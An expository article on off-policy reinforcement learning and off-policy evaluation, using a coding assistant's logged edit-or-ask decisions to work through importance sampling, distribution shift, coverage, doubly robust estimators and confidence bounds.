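# Off-policy learning from logged and out-of-distribution experience: what it offers AI systems and where it can fail

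## Learning from actions that another policy chose

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical rewards, without anyone showing it the correct answers. In the simplest arrangement, the system acts, observes what follows and adjusts, so all its data come from its own current way of acting. Off-policy learning instead evaluates or improves one way of acting using a record of what a different one did. That record may come from an earlier version of the same system, a human expert, another program, or an exploratory variant that tries things the finished system would avoid. Many of the records people would like to learn from are of this kind because they existed before the learner did.

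### A coding assistant and its log

A coding assistant receives a request and can either edit the code at once or ask the user a question first. The state, s, is everything the assistant can see when it chooses (the request, the code and the conversation so far). The actions, a, are editing and asking. The reward, r, is a number that arrives after an action; here it is 1 if the session ends with the user's problem solved and 0 otherwise. An episode is one complete session, and the return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

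The horizon is the number of decisions in one episode, so it depends on what counts as a decision. The assistant's horizon is one if only the opening choice counts, but it may be several dozen if every edit, test run and question counts. A language model that writes the code also makes a decision at every token, so counting tokens gives a horizon in the thousands.

A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the assistant that produced the log chose at random in every session, editing with probability 0.9 and asking a question with probability 0.1, regardless of the request. Sessions succeeded 60% of the time after an edit and 80% of the time after a question. Its developers are now considering a policy that would do each with probability 0.5. In the standard terms, given in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the policy that chose the actions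 in the data is the behaviour policy, and the one under study is the target policy.

The value of a policy is the return it earns on average. V(s) is the value of starting in state s and following the policy from there, and Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If Q is 0.6 for editing and 0.8 for asking, the behaviour policy has a value of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62, and the target policy has a value of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70.

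A thousand logged sessions would contain about 900 edits with 540 successes and 100 questions with 80 successes. The plain average is 62%, which is right for the old policy but eight points too low for the new one. The same log can be used to reach the correct 70% by adjusting for how often the old policy chose each action, for example with importance weights. This also relies on the old assistant having chosen its actions at random. If it had asked questions mainly about easy requests, the 80% would partly reflect how easy those requests were, and comparing it with the success rate for edits would be misleading.

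### On-policy, off-policy and offline

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three settings by where the training data come from. In on-policy learning, the current policy collects fresh data, the learner uses them to update the policy, and the updated policy collects the next round. In classic off-policy learning, each round's data are added to a replay buffer, so the learner trains on data from all its earlier policies as well as the latest one. In offline learning, a behaviour policy, which may be unknown, collects the log once. The learner trains only on that log and does not act until training is over.

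In practice, these terms are used more loosely. "Off-policy" is the broader term and includes methods that keep collecting data as they learn. "Batch" learning often means the offline case, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) warns that it can also mean a learner that takes in one batch, updates, and then gathers another. In principle, making an off-policy method offline requires only a small change, which is to load the log into the replay buffer and run no new trials. Levine and colleagues point out that many methods that work well with a replay buffer fail after this change.

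One reason is that a replay buffer is updated as the policy changes. It holds data from a mixture of recent policies, which limits the gap between the actions in it and the actions the current policy prefers. A frozen log receives no new data as the policy changes, and *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the gap can then grow arbitrarily large.

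On-policy methods are generally simpler and more reliable, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, while off-policy methods can be less stable and slower to converge. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes off-policy learning as potentially much more sample-efficient. Both claims can be true because a learner that reuses its own old trials and other people's needs fewer new ones, even if it takes longer to converge.

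The most obvious attraction is that existing data can be reused. Levine and colleagues cite a robot system, QT-Opt, that learned effective grasping from about 500,000 trials logged during earlier experiments, although further practice on the robot still improved it considerably. A single stream of behaviour can also be used to learn about many policies in parallel, which *Online Off-policy Prediction* (2018) calls a primary motivation for this line of work. The developers of the coding assistant could use one log to compare a policy of asking half the time with one of asking only when a request doesn't name a file.

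In other settings, learning by trial and error is unacceptable. No hospital would let a half-trained policy treat patients to find out which treatments fail, but treatment histories already record what physicians did and what happened next. Similarly, if an old assistant once deleted a user's unsaved work, the log contains both the deletion and its consequence, so a new policy can learn to avoid that action without repeating it.

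### SARSA and Q-learning

Two small algorithms show where the on-policy/off-policy line falls inside an update. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s,a) and revise one entry after each step. The learner has taken action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. SARSA then applies

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where a′ is the action the behaviour policy actually takes next and α is a step size. (The name spells out the sequence: state, action, reward, state, action.) Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, applies

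Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a) ]

where the maximum runs over all actions available in s′, whichever one the behaviour policy takes. Both rules move an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate, a practice called bootstrapping.

Suppose the assistant always starts by reading the repository, which earns no reward, and then chooses between editing and asking. Suppose also that γ is 1 and that the estimates for those two actions are already correct, at 0.6 for editing and 0.8 for asking. SARSA's target for "read the repository" is 0.6 in nine sessions out of ten and 0.8 in the tenth, so its estimate settles around 0.62, the value of the policy that produced the data. Q-learning's target is always 0.8, the value of always asking, which is a policy nobody has run. Averaging the two estimates using the target policy's probabilities, instead of taking the maximum,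 gives a target of 0.70. The estimates differ, even though the sessions are the same, because each rule is based on a different way of choosing the next action.

In a standard teaching example, a learner crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and takes a random action a tenth of the time to explore. Q-learning finds the shortest path, along the edge, which is the best route for a policy that never acts randomly. But the learner still explores during training, so it sometimes falls. SARSA's estimates account for the random actions, so it learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training. If exploration gradually fades out, both methods end up on the shortest path.

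When Q-learning stores its value estimates in a table, it can learn the optimal values from almost any behaviour policy, provided that every action in every state keeps getting updates. This is no longer guaranteed when a neural network replaces the table, and the estimates can become unstable.

### Three kinds of shift

A learner trained on one distribution of data often meets another in use. Researchers call this distribution shift, and the phrase covers at least three different events. The probability of an entire episode helps to separate them:

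p(episode) = d₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

Here d₀ is the distribution of opening states and T describes how the environment responds to an action.

**Input shift** is a change in d₀. The log comes from people who build websites in Python, and the next customers write firmware in C. Both the old and the new policy would face the unfamiliar requests, so the change has nothing to do with which of them is running. "Out-of-distribution" here means rare or absent among the opening requests in the log. (A change in T, such as users who stop answering questions, is likewise a change in the world and not in the policy.)

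**Action shift** is a change in π with the state held fixed. For example, given the same request, the behaviour policy might ask a clarifying question 10% of the time and the new policy 50% of the time. Whether an action is out-of-distribution depends on the behaviour policy's probabilities in that particular state. Asking might be routine for vague requests but out-of-distribution for one-line bug fixes, where the behaviour policy never asks.

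**State shift** follows from action shift when a session lasts more than one step. Each question leads to a state in which the user has just answered, and the new policy reaches such states more often. If the probabilities stay the same at every turn, 1% of the old sessions open with two questions in a row, against 25% of the new ones, and 0.1% open with three, against 12.5%. Such states are out-of-distribution relative to those the behaviour policy visited, even though the incoming requests have not changed.

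The compounding can produce many more mistakes. Levine and colleagues present a result for a learner that has the correct action for every state in its log and errs with probability ε on states like those. Over a horizon of H decisions, the best possible guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner can follow its own policy and get correct labels for the states it reaches, the guarantee improves to Hε. For ε = 0.01 and H = 50, ignoring a constant, that is 25 mistakes versus half a mistake. At each step there is a small chance of slipping into a state unlike those in the log, where the error rate ε no longer applies, so the learner may make mistakes for the rest of the episode. This is the worst case, and an assistant that can undo a bad edit and return to familiar states should do better.

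The shift is also easy to observe. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) compared the state-action pairs in a log with those an agent produced after training on it, and found a clear difference. Part of the cause is that the agent succeeds. If it learns to run by training on a log of random movements, it will spend its time in states that the random policy seldom reached. A log from a single policy makes the problem worse because it covers a narrow range that the agent easily leaves.

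Action shift and state shift cause errors at different stages. The value-learning methods that Levine and colleagues examine train only on states in the log, so state shift causes errors when the finished policy runs. Action shift affects training itself, because the update target needs the value of the action that the *new* policy would take next, and the log may contain no example of it. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* draw a similar line between a problem about the future, meaning the update targets, and a problem about the present, meaning which states receive the updates. They treat the first as the easy one. The second means that state shift can affect training too, because a network with limited capacity fits best the states it sees most, and those are the states the behaviour policy visits most.

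The assistant's developers can investigate why a new policy falls short by keeping the old one running on a small share of traffic. Suppose the new policy was predicted to reach 70% but reaches only 55%. If the old policy has also dropped from its earlier 62%, the requests or the users have probably changed. If the old policy still scores 62%, the shortfall more likely comes from the new policy's actions and the states they lead to.

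### Coverage

Suppose the developers also want to evaluate an opening action that the old assistant never took, running the project's tests. This action might succeed 95% of the time or only 5%. The log would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of the log alone can tell them apart. Any estimate has to rely on an assumption, such as that running tests resembles some action the log does contain.

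A requirement called coverage rules out this situation. Wherever the target policy gives an action a probability above zero, the behaviour policy must do so too. The choice between editing and asking meets this requirement. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* uses a stricter condition, that the ratio of the two policies' probabilities stays bounded. The assistant meets this condition too, because the new policy is at most five times as likely as the old one to take either action.

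Coverage has to hold in each state, and an overall rate can hide a gap. Questions could make up 10% of the actions in a log and still be missing from every session about database migrations. Coverage is also a matter of degree. An action with probability 0.001 formally counts as covered, but a thousand sessions will contain about one example of it, which is not enough to estimate how often the action succeeds.

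A value learner can, however, join pieces of different episodes into a new one that does not appear in the log, as long as the log contains each piece. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It could probably work out how to make a soup with onions and carrots.

Poor coverage is dangerous because nothing in the software signals it. A neural network will estimate the value of running the tests first whether or not the log contains evidence for that estimate. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick actions whose values the network has overestimated. A learner that can act would try the action, see it fail and lower the estimate, but an offline learner can't try it. Only the people who ran the behaviour policy could have provided that trial, by giving the action a small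 probability while they were collecting data.

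## Reweighting logged data

In the coding assistant's log, nine out of ten actions are edits and the rest are questions, but the developers want to evaluate a policy that edits only half the time. Importance sampling, a classical statistical technique, corrects for this difference by giving each logged question more weight and each logged edit less. It requires only the probabilities that the two policies assign to the logged actions, not a model of the users or their code.

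### Deriving the estimator

Write μ for the behaviour policy and π for the target policy. In a given state s, the target policy's average reward is

E_π[r] = Σ π(a|s) · r(s,a)

= Σ μ(a|s) · [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)] · r(s,a) = E_μ[w · r]

where the sums run over all actions. The second line only multiplies and divides by μ(a|s), but it turns an average over the target policy's actions into an average over the behaviour policy's actions, which a log can supply. The ratio w = π(a|s)/μ(a|s) is the importance weight. With n logged sessions, the estimate is the average of weight times reward:

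V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ

For the assistant, an edit has a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 and a question has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 540 successful edits contribute 540 × 0.556 = 300 and the 80 successful questions contribute 80 × 5 = 400, so the estimate is 700/1,000 = 0.70. The unweighted average was 0.62. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many such logs equals the target policy's value, although the estimate from any single log usually differs somewhat.

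This works only if the developers know the propensities. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015), a paper on learning from the logs of systems such as search engines, has the running system record the propensity of each action as it takes it. Errors in these propensities make the estimate wrong. If the log gave propensities of 0.95 for edits and 0.05 for questions, instead of the correct 0.9 and 0.1, each question would have a weight of 10 and the estimated success rate would be an impossible 108%.

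The log must also cover every action the target policy might take. If the old assistant had always edited, every session would have a weight of 0.5 and the estimate would be 0.30, as if the new policy's questions never succeeded. The average weight helps detect this because its expected value is 1 when both conditions hold. Here it would be 0.5, since the log covers only half of what the new policy does.

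### Effective sample size

A question counts nine times as much as an edit, so the estimate depends heavily on just 100 of the 1,000 sessions. The effective sample size puts a number on this loss:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is n. The assistant's weights average 1, and their squares average 0.9 × 0.309 + 0.1 × 25 = 2.78, so its effective sample size is 1,000/2.78 = 360, or 36% of the log.

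This is a rule of thumb, since the formula ignores the rewards. The standard error, the typical size of an estimate's random error, is a more direct measure. Running the new policy for 1,000 fresh sessions would estimate its success rate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The reweighted log has a standard error of 4.1 points, about what 125 fresh sessions would give. The 360 figure is a better guide to the self-normalised estimator described below.

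### Why long episodes are so much harder

When an episode contains several decisions, its weight is the target policy's probability of the whole episode divided by the behaviour policy's. Both probabilities include the same terms for the opening state and the environment's responses, so these cancel, leaving a product with one ratio for each of the H decisions:

w = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_H

The cancellation lets us compute the weights without knowing how users respond to questions. It also means that the weights correct for action shift and the resulting state shift, but not for a change in the users themselves.

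Suppose each session now contains ten independent choices between editing and asking, with the same probabilities as before. The mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, so the mean squared weight is 2.78¹⁰, or about 27,000.

| Decisions per episode | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 1,000 logged episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 360 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 130 |
| 3 | 21 | 47 |
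| 5 | 165 | 6 |
| 10 | 27,000 | 0.04 |

An effective size of 0.04 episodes means that the log contains almost no information about the new policy, because the sessions that policy would usually produce are rare in the log. Under the new policy, 62% of sessions would contain at least five questions, but only about one in 600 of the old sessions does. A log of 1,000 sessions probably contains one or two of them, each with a weight of at least 165. The sessions with no questions make up 35% of the log but have a weight of only about 0.003 each. In most logs the estimate will therefore be too low. Occasionally, though, a log will include a successful session with six questions, which has a weight of nearly 1,500 and adds 1.5 to the estimated success rate.

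*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that this pattern is general. Under mild conditions on the environment, the weight of a logged episode shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, even though the average weight over all possible episodes stays at 1. The assistant's typical weight falls by about 31% with every decision, so after 50 decisions it is roughly one hundred-millionth. The paper also proves that, under somewhat stronger conditions, the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially with the horizon.

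The rate of growth depends on how far apart the two policies are. If the new policy asked questions 12% of the time instead of 50%, the mean squared weight would be only 1.0044 per decision, and 1,000 ten-decision episodes would be worth about 960 fresh ones. But small differences compound over long episodes. With 1,000 decisions per episode, 1,000 logged episodes would be worth about 12 fresh ones. A language model can easily choose more than 1,000 tokens in a single answer, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) calls weights on whole episodes impractical for training such models. Developers often weight single tokens instead.

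### Per-decision weights

The estimator above multiplies every reward by the weight of the entire episode, including decisions made after the reward arrived. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, leave those later ratios out. If r_t is the reward that follows decision t, the estimate for one episode is

w₁r₁ + γ w₁w₂r₂ + γ² w₁w₂w₃r₃ + …

and the final estimate averages this over the log. The estimator is still unbiased. Later decisions can't change a reward that has already arrived, and their ratios average 1 whatever happened earlier, so removing them leaves the expected value unchanged.

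In a ten-decision session, the first reward now has a mean squared weight of 2.78 instead of 27,000. The tenth reward's weight doesn't change, because all ten decisions came before it. The coding assistant's only reward arrives at the end of the session, so this repair makes no difference there.

Discounting can help because it shrinks the late rewards, which have the most variable weights. Liu and colleagues show that the variance grows only with the square of the horizon if γ times the largest possible ratio is at most 1. The assistant's largest ratio is 5, so γ would have to be 0.2 or less, and a reward three steps away would count for less than 1% of its undiscounted value. When γ is close to 1 and rewards arrive at a steady rate, the variance still grows exponentially.

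Per-decision weights can even increase the variance. Liu and colleagues constructed several two-step problems and calculated the variances exactly. Per-decision weights raised the variance from 0.12 to 0.24 in one problem and lowered it from 0.54 to 0.45 in another. In an extreme case, every episode has a reward of 1 after the first decision and −1 after the second, so its return is always 0, and multiplying that return by the episode's weight always gives exactly the right answer. Per-decision weights multiply the two rewards by different numbers, so the rewards no longer cancel. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance can't increase if episodes with larger weights also tend to have larger weighted rewards, a condition they expect to hold when the target policy is close to optimal.

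### Self-normalised weights

The number of questions in the log is itself random, and the plain estimator is very sensitive to it. If the log happened to contain 120 questions instead of 100, with the same success rates, the estimate would rise from 0.70 to 0.77. The average weight would also rise, from 1 to 1.09. Self-normalised importance sampling uses this second fact to correct the first, by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

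V̂ = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The estimate from the unlucky log is then 0.71. Over many logs of 1,000 sessions, the standard error falls from 4.1 points to 2.2. The estimate always lies between the lowest and highest observed rewards, so an estimated success rate of 108% is no longer possible.

This method introduces a small bias. With only one logged session, the weight cancels and the estimate equals that session's reward, which averages 0.62, the old policy's value. As the log grows, the estimate moves from the old policy's value towards the new one's. With 1,000 sessions, the remaining bias is about 0.02 points, which is negligible compared with the reduction in random error.

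Precup and colleagues compared the methods on 100 randomly generated problems, each with 100 states and two actions. The target policy chose the first action 80% of the time. One behaviour policy chose it 50% of the time and the other only 20%, which gives mean squared weights of 1.36 and 3.25 per decision. Over 1,000 episodes, plain weights were slow and had high variance, while self-normalised weights did much better. Per-decision weights were fairly efficient in the long run with the first behaviour policy but slow with the second. Combining self-normalisation with per-decision weights did poorly with both behaviour policies, which surprised the researchers. The best method overall used no propensities but relied on bootstrapping.

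Self-normalisation also fails over long horizons, because one episode's weight can be much larger than all the others combined. The estimate is then essentially that episode's return, which stays in a sensible range but is only one sample. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that, in the worst case, even reducing the mean squared error by a constant factor can take a number of episodes that grows as 2^H, where H is the horizon.

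Another estimator uses the average weight in an additive correction instead of dividing by it. If V̂ is the plain estimate and w̄ is the average weight in the log, this estimator is V̂ − β(w̄ − 1), which is unbiased for any fixed β. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes self-normalisation as a standard tool among practitioners but argues for the additive form. In the assistant's case the choice hardly matters, since the best β reduces the standard error only from 2.22 points to 2.16. Doubly robust estimation, explained in the next section, replaces the constant β with a prediction for each state and action.

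### Truncated weights

A third repair is to cap the weights at M, replacing w with min(M, w). This limits how much any one session can affect the estimate, but the capped sessions count for less than they should.

Suppose the developers cap the assistant's weights at 2. Each edit keeps its weight of 0.556, but the weight of each question falls from 5 to 2, and the estimate becomes (300 + 160)/1,000 = 0.46. This is lower than the success rate of either action, so no mixture of editing and asking could produce it. The estimate is too low because capping removes 30% of the total weight while the sum is still divided by 1,000.

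Normalising the capped weights gives 460/700 ≈ 0.66. This is a plausible number, but it is the value of a policy that asks 29% of the time, not of the new policy, which asks 50% of the time. The old policy asks 10% of the time.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 0.70 | 4.1 |
| Self-normalised | 0.70 | 2.2 |
| Capped at 2 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| Capped at 2 and self-normalised | 0.66 | 1.7 |
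| 1,000 fresh sessions with the new policy | 0.70 | 1.4 |

With 1,000 sessions, capping makes the self-normalised estimate worse, because it removes half a point of random error but adds four points of bias. With 100 sessions, the random errors would be about three times as large, and capping combined with self-normalisation would do about as well as self-normalisation alone. The right cap therefore depends on the size of the log as well as on the policies. As a rule of thumb, Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting the cap to the largest propensity divided by the smallest. For the assistant that is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which would leave both weights unchanged.

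### Propensity overfitting

So far the developers have chosen the target policy before looking at the log. Learning a policy from the log is harder, because an optimiser compares a huge number of policies and picks the one with the highest estimate. Some policies have high estimates because they are good, and others because the weights happen to inflate their estimates.

For example, a flexible enough policy could recognise every request in the log and repeat whatever the old assistant did. It would give each logged action a probability of 1, so edits would have a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11 and questions a weight of 10. Its estimated success rate would be (540 × 1.11 + 80 × 10)/1,000 = 140%. If success depends only on the action and chance, running this policy on the same requests would give 62%, because it would take the same actions as the old assistant.

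Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting in a second 2015 paper, *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. The learner can raise its estimated reward just by making the logged actions more probable, whether or not they worked, whereas in ordinary overfitting it fits chance patterns in the rewards. In their example, there are k possible inputs and k possible actions. Each input has one right action, which earns 2, and any other action earns 1. The behaviour policy picks uniformly at random. If no input appears twice in the log, a policy that memorises the logged actions has an estimated reward of at least k. With k = 100, the estimate is at least 100, although no policy can earn more than 2.

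Subtracting 2 from every reward would make no difference in ordinary supervised learning, but in this example it reverses the error. The right action now earns 0 and the others earn −1, so a policy that avoids every logged action gets an estimate of 0, the same score as a perfect policy.

Swaminathan and Joachims found the same behaviour in experiments. They used standard datasets in which each item has several correct labels, and trained a weak behaviour policy on 5% of the data. This policy guessed labels for the training items, and the log recorded how many labels were wrong but not which ones. On TMC, a dataset with 22 possible labels, their earlier learning method produced a policy with an average weight of 2.8 when all rewards were positive. When all rewards were negative, the average weight was 0.000, so the policy had learned to avoid the logged labels almost completely. It got 17.3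 labels wrong per item, which is worse than random guessing, while the policy trained with positive rewards got 2.15 wrong. A self-normalised version of the method produced policies with an average weight of 0.94 and about 2.1 wrong labels per item in both cases.

Self-normalisation works here because multiplying every weight by the same factor no longer changes the estimate. For the assistant, it reduces the memorising policy's estimate from 140% to 70%, which is still eight percentage points too high. It also doesn't prevent ordinary overfitting, since a policy that repeats the logged actions that succeeded and chooses a different action wherever the logged one failed has a self-normalised estimate of 100%.

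### Penalising variance

The earlier method, counterfactual risk minimisation, makes the learner pay for uncertainty. Swaminathan and Joachims state it in terms of losses. In terms of rewards, the learner looks for the policy that maximises

V̂(π) − λ √(Var(w·r)/n)

where Var(w·r) is the variance of the weighted rewards across the log, usually with capped weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the standard error of the estimate, so the learner is maximising a cautious guess at each policy's value.

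With λ = 1 and the assistant's weights uncapped, always asking has an estimated value of 0.80 and a standard error of about 0.09 on 1,000 logged sessions, so its score is 0.71. The even split between editing and asking scores 0.66, and the old policy scores 0.60. With only 100 sessions, the penalty is about three times as large, and always asking scores 0.53, below the old policy's 0.57. Asking about a quarter of the time then scores highest, at 0.58. A larger log therefore justifies a larger change from the old policy.

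The penalty comes from a bound that holds for every policy under consideration at once, with high probability. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) points out that when the variance is small enough, the bound's main error term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the usual 1/√n. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (2023) describes the penalty as a way to limit how much the new policy differs from the old one, and reports on a successor that penalises a measure of that difference directly.

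In the original experiments, the penalty reduced errors on all four datasets. The number of wrong labels per item fell from 2.81 to 2.20 on TMC, but only from 0.921 to 0.918 on LYRL. The penalty also helped the self-normalised method, whose error on TMC rose from 2.07 to 3.61 without it.

However, the penalty can push a learner away from the logged actions. If a policy avoids all of them, its weighted rewards are all zero, so they have no variance and the penalty is zero. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which gives such a policy the worst possible estimate. They also warn against setting λ too high, because the penalty can then outweigh the estimated reward of every other policy.

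In tests with more deterministic behaviour policies, the learner still found improvements as long as some randomness remained, though the gains were usually smaller. When the behaviour policy almost always chose its most probable action, the learner could only match a policy that always takes that action.

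## Predicting a policy's performance before it is run

Before anyone uses the new policy, the coding assistant's developers want to know whether asking questions half the time will beat the old success rate of 62%. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the log. Importance weighting does so without predicting any rewards, which keeps the estimate unbiased but makes it very noisy when sessions are long. Other methods reduce the noise by adding a reward prediction, which may be wrong.

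### The direct method

The direct method fits a model r̂(s,a) that predicts the reward for each action in each state. It then averages the predictions using the target policy's probabilities:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|sᵢ) · r̂(sᵢ,a)

If the model predicts the logged success rates, 0.6 for editing and 0.8 for asking, the estimate is 0.70. Its standard error is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for plain importance weights.

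If the model instead predicts 0.5 for both actions, the estimate is 0.50, however many sessions the log contains. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that such errors can occur because the model is trained without knowledge of the target policy. It may therefore be accurate mainly in cases that seldom arise under that policy. In this example, nine-tenths of the assistant's training examples are edits, but half of the new policy's value depends on questions. Jiang and Li (2015) add in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

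### The doubly robust estimator

The log does show how far the model's predictions were from the rewards that arrived. The doubly robust estimator uses importance weights to correct for those errors:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|sᵢ) · r̂(sᵢ,aᵢ′=a) + wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

Here aᵢ is the action in the log and aᵢ′ is the action the target policy might take instead, so the first term is the direct method's estimate. The bad model predicts 0.5 for everything. Edits succeeded 0.1 more often than it predicted, which contributes 900 × 0.556 × 0.1 = 50. Questions succeeded 0.3 more often, which contributes 100 × 5 × 0.3 = 150. The correction is 200/1,000 = 0.20, which raises the estimate from 0.50 to the correct 0.70.

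The standard error is 2.6 points with this model and 2.2 with an accurate one, compared with 4.1 for plain weights. It is lower because the weights now multiply the prediction errors, which are smaller than the rewards.

A "doubly robust" estimate is right on average if either the reward model or the recorded propensities are right. Dudík and colleagues show that its bias is the average of Δ · δ, where Δ is the model's error for an action and δ is 1 minus the ratio of the true propensity to the recorded one. The table shows the average estimates when the log records the correct propensities, 0.9 and 0.1, and when it records 0.95 and 0.05 instead.

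| Method | Correct propensities | Wrong propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 0.70 | 1.08 |
| Direct method, model predicts 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Doubly robust, accurate model | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When both ingredients are wrong, the estimate is wrong too, although here it is closer than either method alone.

Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine classification datasets of 214 to 20,000 items. They treated each label as an action and revealed only whether one randomly chosen label was correct. They used a classifier trained on the full labels as the target policy, so they could compute its true error rate. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method with a linear model had a large bias. Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less.

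The sessions used for the correction must not also have been used to train the reward model or the target policy, a condition that is easy to violate in practice. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the log into parts, correcting each part with a model trained on the others, and averaging the results, so that every session still contributes to the estimate.

### Sessions with several decisions

For longer sessions, the direct method needs a model of what happens next as well as of the reward. It starts at the last decision and works backwards, computing the estimated value of each action, Q̂(s,a), and of each state, V̂(s). Jiang and Li apply the doubly robust correction at every step of the same recursion:

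D_t = V̂(s_t) + w_t · [ r_t + γ D_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t,a_t) ]

D is zero after the last decision, and D₁ is the episode's estimate. Setting Q̂ and V̂ to zero everywhere turns the estimator into per-decision importance sampling.

One test of the doubly robust estimator used Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must climb a hill, with 100 decisions per episode and 5,000 episodes from a random policy. At its best split of the data, the estimator beat plain and self-normalised per-decision weights in all four comparisons. Even a constant guess in place of Q̂, the estimated action values, helped most of the time. In a sailing task, self-normalised weights matched the doubly robust estimator in two of four comparisons.

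However, even a good model can't remove the randomness in outcomes, which the weights still multiply. Jiang and Li prove a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator that makes no assumptions about which histories are equivalent. Suppose the assistant makes ten decisions and the session's chance of success stays between 0.6 and 0.8 whatever it decides. The mean squared weight is about 27,000, so even with perfect value estimates, the standard error from 1,000 sessions would exceed 200 percentage points. An estimator can get below this limit only by making extra assumptions or accepting some bias.

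### State-density ratios

One useful assumption is that the current state contains everything about the past that matters. An evaluator can then ask how often each policy visits a state, without caring how it got there. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, apply importance weights to those visits instead of to whole sequences of actions. If d_π(s) and d_μ(s) are the long-run shares of time that the two policies spend in state s, the target policy's average reward per step is

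E_μ[ (d_π(s)/d_μ(s)) · (π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) · r ]

Suppose users rate every reply, and the only thing that matters about the past is whether the assistant's previous action was a question. The assistant is in the "just asked" state 10% of the time under the old policy and 50% under the new one, so the state ratio is 5 in that state and 0.556 in the other. The combined weight, which is the state ratio times the action ratio, never exceeds 25 and has a mean square of 7.7, whether a session has ten decisions or a thousand.

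The developers can calculate these ratios because the example is so simple. In general, nobody has run the target policy, so developers must estimate the ratio d_π/d_μ as well. If the ratios are correct, the weighted flow of logged visits into each state matches that state's own weighted share. Liu, Tang and colleagues train the ratio by minimising the largest violation of this condition over a set of test functions.

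This benefit comes with a new source of bias. If success depends on how many questions the user has answered in total but the state records only the last action, the estimate will be wrong even with unlimited data. The log must also contain every state the new policy would visit.

### Choosing an estimator

No single method is best in every case. In the experiments of *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025), unbiased estimators improved as the log grew and as the logging policy and the policy being evaluated became more alike, while the biased direct method did best with small samples and very different policies. The paper also combined importance weighting, self-normalised weighting and doubly robust estimation into a weighted average, which gave a tighter confidence interval and a smaller error than any of the three alone.

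Automatic tuning can fail to improve an estimator. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compared six estimators for policies that choose k recipients at equal cost. Two were hybrids that use the data to tune themselves, and the tuning led both back to the simpler method they were meant to improve on.

### Lower bounds

A best guess of 70% is less useful for a release decision than a figure the new policy will almost certainly reach. One guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If each of n independent estimates lies within a range of width b, their average is within

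b · √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The assistant's weighted rewards lie between 0 and 5. With 1,000 sessions and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.21, so the developers can be confident only that the new policy succeeds at least 49% of the time. That doesn't justify replacing a policy that succeeds 62% of the time. They would need about 7,200 sessions to bring the margin down to 0.08.

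With ten decisions per session, the largest weight is 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, and the margin is about 420,000. The resulting guarantee, that the success rate is above −420,000, is useless because a success rate can't be below zero. Jiang and Li mention more sophisticated bounds, developed by Philip Thomas and colleagues in 2015, but say that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice.

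The common substitute is a normal approximation, which subtracts about two standard errors from the estimate to get a lower limit. For the single-decision assistant, this limit is 0.62 with plain weights and 0.66 with the doubly robust estimator and an accurate model. The approximation can fail when a few rare sessions should carry most of the weight. If the log contains none of them, the standard error looks small because it is calculated without them.

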